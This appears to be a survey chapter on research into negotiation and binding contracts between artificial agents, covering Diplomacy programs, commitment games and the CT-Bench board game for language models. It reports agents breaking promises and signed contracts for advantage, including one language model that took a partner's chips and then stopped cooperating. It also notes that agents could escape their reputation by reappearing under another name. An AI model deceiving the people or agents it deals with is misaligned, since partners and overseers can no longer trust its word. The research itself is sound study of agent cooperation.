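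### Talks in parallel when only one deal can stand

Valuation is much easier when a buyer needs only one of the deals. Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, study a program that must buy one item to fill a customer's order. It has time for only one round of talks, so it approaches m sellers at once with the same maximum price b. If each seller accepts with probability q, the chance that at least one accepts is S = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ, and the buyer's expected profit is

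(v − b) × S − L × (1 − S) − c × m − e × (mq − S).

Here v is the value of filling the order, L is the loss from failing to fill it, and c is the cost of each conversation. The last term covers sellers who accept but aren't needed. There are mq − S of them on average, and turning each one away costs e.

In one of Xu and Zhu's examples, filling the order is worth 1.4 and failing to fill it costs 0.2. There are 20 sellers, whose lowest acceptable prices average 1 but vary widely. Each conversation costs 0.01 and each cancellation costs 0.05. The best plan is to approach 14 sellers and pay at most 0.58. Each seller has a 15% chance of accepting, but there is a 90% chance that at least one will. The expected profit is 0.519. A buyer that could talk to only one seller would have to offer more and would expect to earn 0.090.

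Xu and Zhu prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a buyer that talks to more sellers should never raise its maximum price and will usually lower it. But more conversations aren't always better, because with the price fixed, each extra one adds less to the chance of success than the one before but costs just as much.

They compared their method with simpler rules in 1,944 versions of the market. Talking to one seller captured 61% of the available gain, and talking to all of them 86%. No simpler rule could outscore their method, because it maximizes the formula used for scoring, but the figures show how much of the gain a simple rule can miss. They ran no language models, so the results concern how many talks to start and what limit to set, not how well a program bargains.

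The biggest danger they found is that sellers' prices may move together, for instance because of a shared shortage. If the correlation is strong and the buyer ignores it, the expected profit in the example falls from 0.519 to 0.042. A buyer that accounts for the correlation approaches only four sellers, offers each a better price, and has an expected profit of 0.169.

The plan also depends on the buyer being able to back out cheaply. In the example, at least two sellers accept in 65% of cases, and the buyer cancels an average of 1.2 agreements for every order. If each acceptance instead bound the buyer to pay, and extra items were worthless to it, the cost e would be the full price of 0.58. The same plan would then lose 0.12 on average, and the buyer would do better to talk to one seller.

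## Do artificial agents gain from being able to bind themselves?

Xu and Zhu's buyer could approach 14 sellers at once because it could cheaply drop those it didn't need. That freedom is a disadvantage when a program needs others to act first, because they have little reason to rely on a promise that its maker can drop. Researchers have tested what programs gain by giving up this freedom, beginning with the board game Diplomacy.

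### Contracts in Diplomacy

Diplomacy has seven players, who command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and try to own a majority of its supply centres. In every round the players negotiate and then give orders to all their units, which move at the same time. One unit can support another, even another player's. Two players who coordinate can therefore take ground that neither could take alone, but the rules do not bind them to any agreement they make.

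Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, changed that rule. They started with programs that had learned to play without talking, first by imitating human games and then by trial and error, and let pairs of them sign contracts. A contract restricts the orders each program may give in the next turn. Dave de Jonge has built negotiating players on a similar principle. Each deal between a few players removes moves from the game, and the players plan with the moves that remain.

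Kramár and colleagues tried two ways of reaching a contract. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract available to each pair of players is a promise of peace. Under it, neither player may move into a province that the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre that the other owns, or help anyone else to do so. The contract takes effect if both players propose it.

Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a player can send each other player a contract specifying every order the two will give next turn. Each player then picks one contract from those it has sent or received, and a contract takes effect only if both parties pick it. A player can therefore have only one partner per turn, and a greedy offer will probably lose to a better one from someone else.

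A program evaluates a contract by simulating the next turn many times and estimating each player's chance of winning. It searches for deals that score well under the Nash bargaining solution, which compares deals by the product of the players' gains over having no deal.

In games that mixed programs with and without contracts, those that could sign them won up to 2.49 times as often under Propose-Choose, and up to 56% more often with peace contracts. Their advantage grew with the number of players that could sign.

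The ratio of 2.49 makes the benefit to signatories look larger than it is. If it comes from games with six signatories and one outsider, as the trend suggests, each signatory won about 15.6% of the time and the outsider about 6.3%, whereas seven equal players would each win 14.3%. In that case, most of the gap comes from the outsider winning less, not the signatories winning more. Because the players compete for a single prize, contracts can't make all seven better off, and pairs gain only at the expense of the rest. The comparison also can't separate the value of binding from the value of talking, since the outsiders could neither bind themselves nor talk.

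### When a player can break its word

Kramár and colleagues then let some programs break contracts they had signed. One type, the Conditional Deviator, looks for its best orders given that its partner obeys the contract, including orders that the contract forbids. It won two to three times as often as programs that always kept their contracts.

Breaking contracts became much less advantageous when the other players refused to deal with a contract-breaker for the rest of the game. Punishing the breaker worked even better, which a Sanctioning Agent does by choosing orders that maximise its own chance of winning minus the breaker's. For example, if one set of orders would give it a 30% chance and the breaker 20%, and another would give them 25% and 5%, it chooses the second, giving up 5 percentage points to lower the breaker's chance by 15. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional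 Deviators won less often than the Sanctioning Agents did.

A Conditional Deviator breaks a contract for even a slight gain, so the researchers also tuned a program that keeps every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one is large and the other players are too weak to retaliate much. Against six Sanctioning Agents, the best version kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and won only 1.7% more often than they did, a difference of about a quarter of a percentage point. In the few games where it broke a contract, it did so on average on turn 82 of about 101. It won 53% of those games, but it might have won many of them without breaking a contract, because its rivals were already weak.

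Punishment therefore did almost as much as an outside enforcer could have. But punishing also hurts the player that does it, so each player would do better to leave it to the others. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, and that programs that kept learning might stop punishing.

In the same year, Meta presented Cicero, a program that combines a dialogue module with a strategic one. *AI Moral Enhancement* describes its play as human-level. Cicero negotiated in English under the ordinary rules, so its promises were not binding. Later tests of binding commitments have used smaller games, where the effect of a contract is easier to see.

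### A plan that binds only if everyone commits

A commitment to work 100 hours did not help A in a single exchange with B, because it held whatever B did. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, make each agent's commitment depend on everyone else's. In their Markov Commitment Games, every round has three stages:

1. Each agent proposes an action for itself, and all the agents see the proposals.
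2. Each agent decides whether to commit to the combined plan.
3. If all of them commit, each must do what it proposed. If even one declines, the plan binds nobody and each agent chooses freely.

They apply this to a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents that cooperate lose 1 each, and two that defect lose 2 each. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Without commitments, each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

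Now suppose each agent proposes to cooperate, commits only if the other has proposed the same, and defects if there is no deal. An agent that proposed to defect or declined to commit would get no deal and lose 2 instead of 1. Neither agent can gain by changing its plan alone, so cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so the agents have to find the better one.

In Zhu and colleagues' learning method, each agent learns by trial and error what to propose, when to commit, and what to do without a deal. It also calculates how a small change in its proposal would affect the others' willingness to commit, and therefore its own reward. It needs the others' decision rules, or its own estimates of them, to do this. An optional penalty discourages proposals that leave any agent worse off than it would be without a deal. The penalty helps the agents find good plans,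 but it means they are not learning from self-interest alone.

The commitment agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents that learned independently, without commitments, ended up defecting, and so did agents that could sign contracts to transfer rewards to each other. The agents with transfers had trouble finding a good contract. If a lone defector had to transfer 1.5 of reward to its partner, each agent would do better by cooperating, whatever the other did. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran this method without a hand-picked set of contracts, so the result is weak evidence against transfers in general.

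In another game, two agents start at opposite ends of a row of four squares and play for 16 rounds. In every round, each square an agent has advanced is worth 1 to that agent and −2 to the other. If both stay on their starting squares, they get 0, and if both advance all the way, each loses 3 per round. The commitment agents learned to stay on their starting squares, unlike the agents trained by other methods.

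Promises that last only one round are sometimes too short. In another of the games, each agent either gives way or stands firm. If only one gives way, it loses 1 and the other gains 2. Otherwise both get nothing. No plan for a single round benefits both, so one-round promises don't help. If the agents take turns giving way, each gains a net 1 every two rounds, and they learned to do this once the researchers let them commit to several rounds at a time. The country that would not give way first on farm trade had the same problem and also needed both concessions in one package.

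Zhu and colleagues also ran a public goods game with up to ten agents, in which the group's contributions grow by half and everyone shares the result equally. (The printed formula leaves out the equal sharing, but the results fit only if it is included.) If a full contribution is 1, the group can gain at most 0.5 per agent.

| Agents | Plans that all agents accepted | Total gain | Best possible total |
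|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 0.997 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 99.4% | 1.491 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 1.989 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 3.659 | 5.0 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method scales well because the agents almost always agree. But the total for five agents is what four contributors would produce, which suggests that one of the five usually proposes to give nothing. The others still have a reason to commit, since each gains 0.2 from the plan and nothing without it, while the free rider gains 1.2. The rule stops agents from breaking a plan, but they can still propose a lopsided one that the others will accept.

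### Language models crossing a board

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares promises and contracts between language-model agents. In its test, CT-Bench, two players called Red and Blue cross a board of 16 squares from one corner to the opposite one. To enter a square, a player must give up one chip of that square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips, which can be used to enter the goal square. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for each chip it has left, or nothing if it doesn't reach the goal. If both take the shortest route, they score 70 each.

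Each player can cross the 20 independent boards alone. On the 20 mutually dependent boards, each player needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40 boards, which are asymmetric, Red can cross alone but Blue needs Red's help.

In the main version of the game, a player can promise to pay for some of the other's later moves but can later refuse to pay. The researchers then added contracts, which the players negotiate before anyone moves. In one type, the players list the squares on which each will pay for the other, and code transfers the chips automatically. In another, they make the same kind of agreement in ordinary language, and a judge model reads the conversation at every move to decide whether the agreement covers that move. In a third, each player promises the other a share of the 20 points for finishing, and code enforces the promise.

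Wyse and colleagues tested six 2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba. Each was told to be selfish and played against a copy of itself. The scores below are the two players' total as a share of the maximum, averaged over all the boards.

| Model | Promises broken without a contract | No contract | Squares, code | Squares, judge | Points, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
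| Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Llama Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Llama Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Average | 32% | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Code-enforced contracts over squares raised the average score from 0.77 to 0.89, and almost all the gain came from the three models that had scored lowest without them. Llama Scout broke more than half its promises and gained nothing, so how often a model breaks promises doesn't predict very well how much a contract will help it.

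The contracts didn't make the models more honest. Even with a code-enforced list of squares in place, the models broke 29% of the promises they made outside it, and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%. But the models made 38% fewer of these promises, because the contract now covered some of what they would otherwise have promised.

Binding should matter most when one side has to act before the other, and a second version of the game supports this. When the players swapped chips on the spot, so there was no promise to break, the same contracts raised the average only from 0.81 to 0.84.

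Wyse and colleagues also paired different models on the mutually dependent boards. The table lists the average score of the player that moved first, then the other player's.

| First and second player | No contract | Squares, enforced by code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 69.5 and 60.5 | 60.0 and 60.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 63.0 and 70.5 | 60.8 and 59.0 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | 0.0 and 8.0 | 54.0 and 47.2 |
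| Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 51.5 and 3.2 | 65.2 and 48.5 |

Qwen-3-30B kept 6 of the 133 promises it made to GPT-4.1. When it went first, it used GPT-4.1's chips to finish and then stopped cooperating. The contract protected GPT-4.1 from this and also raised Qwen-3-30B's score, because a partner that can rely on getting help in return is more useful than one that has been cheated and can't continue.

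Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, which broke about a quarter of its own. A contract ended GPT-4.1's advantage but didn't raise Haiku's score, and the pair's total fell by 10 to 14 points. Agreeing on a list of squares in advance may sometimes have been less useful than making promises along the way.

### Where the contracts fell short

On the mutually dependent boards, both players reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a list of squares enforced by code, and 46% with the judge.

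Of the 1,155 moves the judge approved under contracts, only three were mistakes, though this check could not reveal moves it wrongly refused. Wyse and colleagues think the trouble lay in how the players treated their agreement. Under either kind of enforcement, the contracts covered about 1.3 squares per player, but each player needed help with two. The players had to arrange the rest during the game, yet they proposed only 1.4 further arrangements per game with a judged contract, compared with 3.0 under code. When players with a judged contract declined to trade, they gave the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under code. A binding deal that settles part of a problem can evidently leave the parties worse off than no deal if they act as though it settled everything.

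On the asymmetric boards, the code-enforced list raised Blue's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to Red's. Red could have done better. Suppose Red can finish alone with 70 points. Red loses 5 points if it covers one of Blue's moves, but if Blue covers two of Red's moves in return, Red ends with 75 points and Blue with 65 instead of nothing. To get the extra points, Red would have to find a new route that crosses blue squares. The models seldom managed this, and in about half of their contracts on these boards each side covered the same number of squares. Both players did better than they could have done alone on 6% of the asymmetric boards, compared with none when they had only promises.

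A points contract is a simpler way for Blue to pay Red. In one game between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red demanded all 20 of the points Blue would earn for finishing and settled for 18. But these contracts don't enforce the promise to supply chips, and they rely on Red to see that it now earns more if Blue finishes. On average, they barely raised the joint score.

Contracts helped a little with the problem of the last step. On some mutually dependent boards, both squares next to the goal are the same colour, so one player needs the other's chip just before the finish, when the other may need nothing in return. At that point, the player in the stronger position broke 30% of its promises without a contract and 21% with a share of the other's points at stake.

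### Binding without a sequence to plan

None of these tests gives an agent much chance to plan the order of its deals. Diplomacy comes closest, with seven players and many possible pairs. But the programs choose their contracts simultaneously, and every contract expires after one turn, so a player never has to decide whom to bind first. In Zhu and colleagues' games, all the agents commit to one plan together. In CT-Bench, two players negotiate a single contract before they move. The evidence is therefore much better on whether binding helps than on whether programs can order a long series of binding deals well. The games of Benac and colleagues and ANAC's 2025 league test that skill, but their deals are binding by assumption.

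The tests also enforce contracts automatically, because the same software runs the game and carries out the contracts. Outside a game, someone has to check whether an agent has done what it promised. Wyse and colleagues point out that people can start and stop AI agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to lose. The punishments that made Diplomacy programs keep their agreements worked because the same seven players faced each other for about a hundred turns. Such punishments would do little to deter an agent that can break a contract and return under another name, so its partners would need a deposit or an enforcer that can act against its owner.

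If contracts in Diplomacy lasted for several turns and the players signed them one at a time, researchers could use the game to test both binding and sequence. They could compare programs that choose their next partner with identical programs that meet the others in random order. If the programs that choose win more often, they have learned something about sequence that they couldn't have learned from a single round of contracts.
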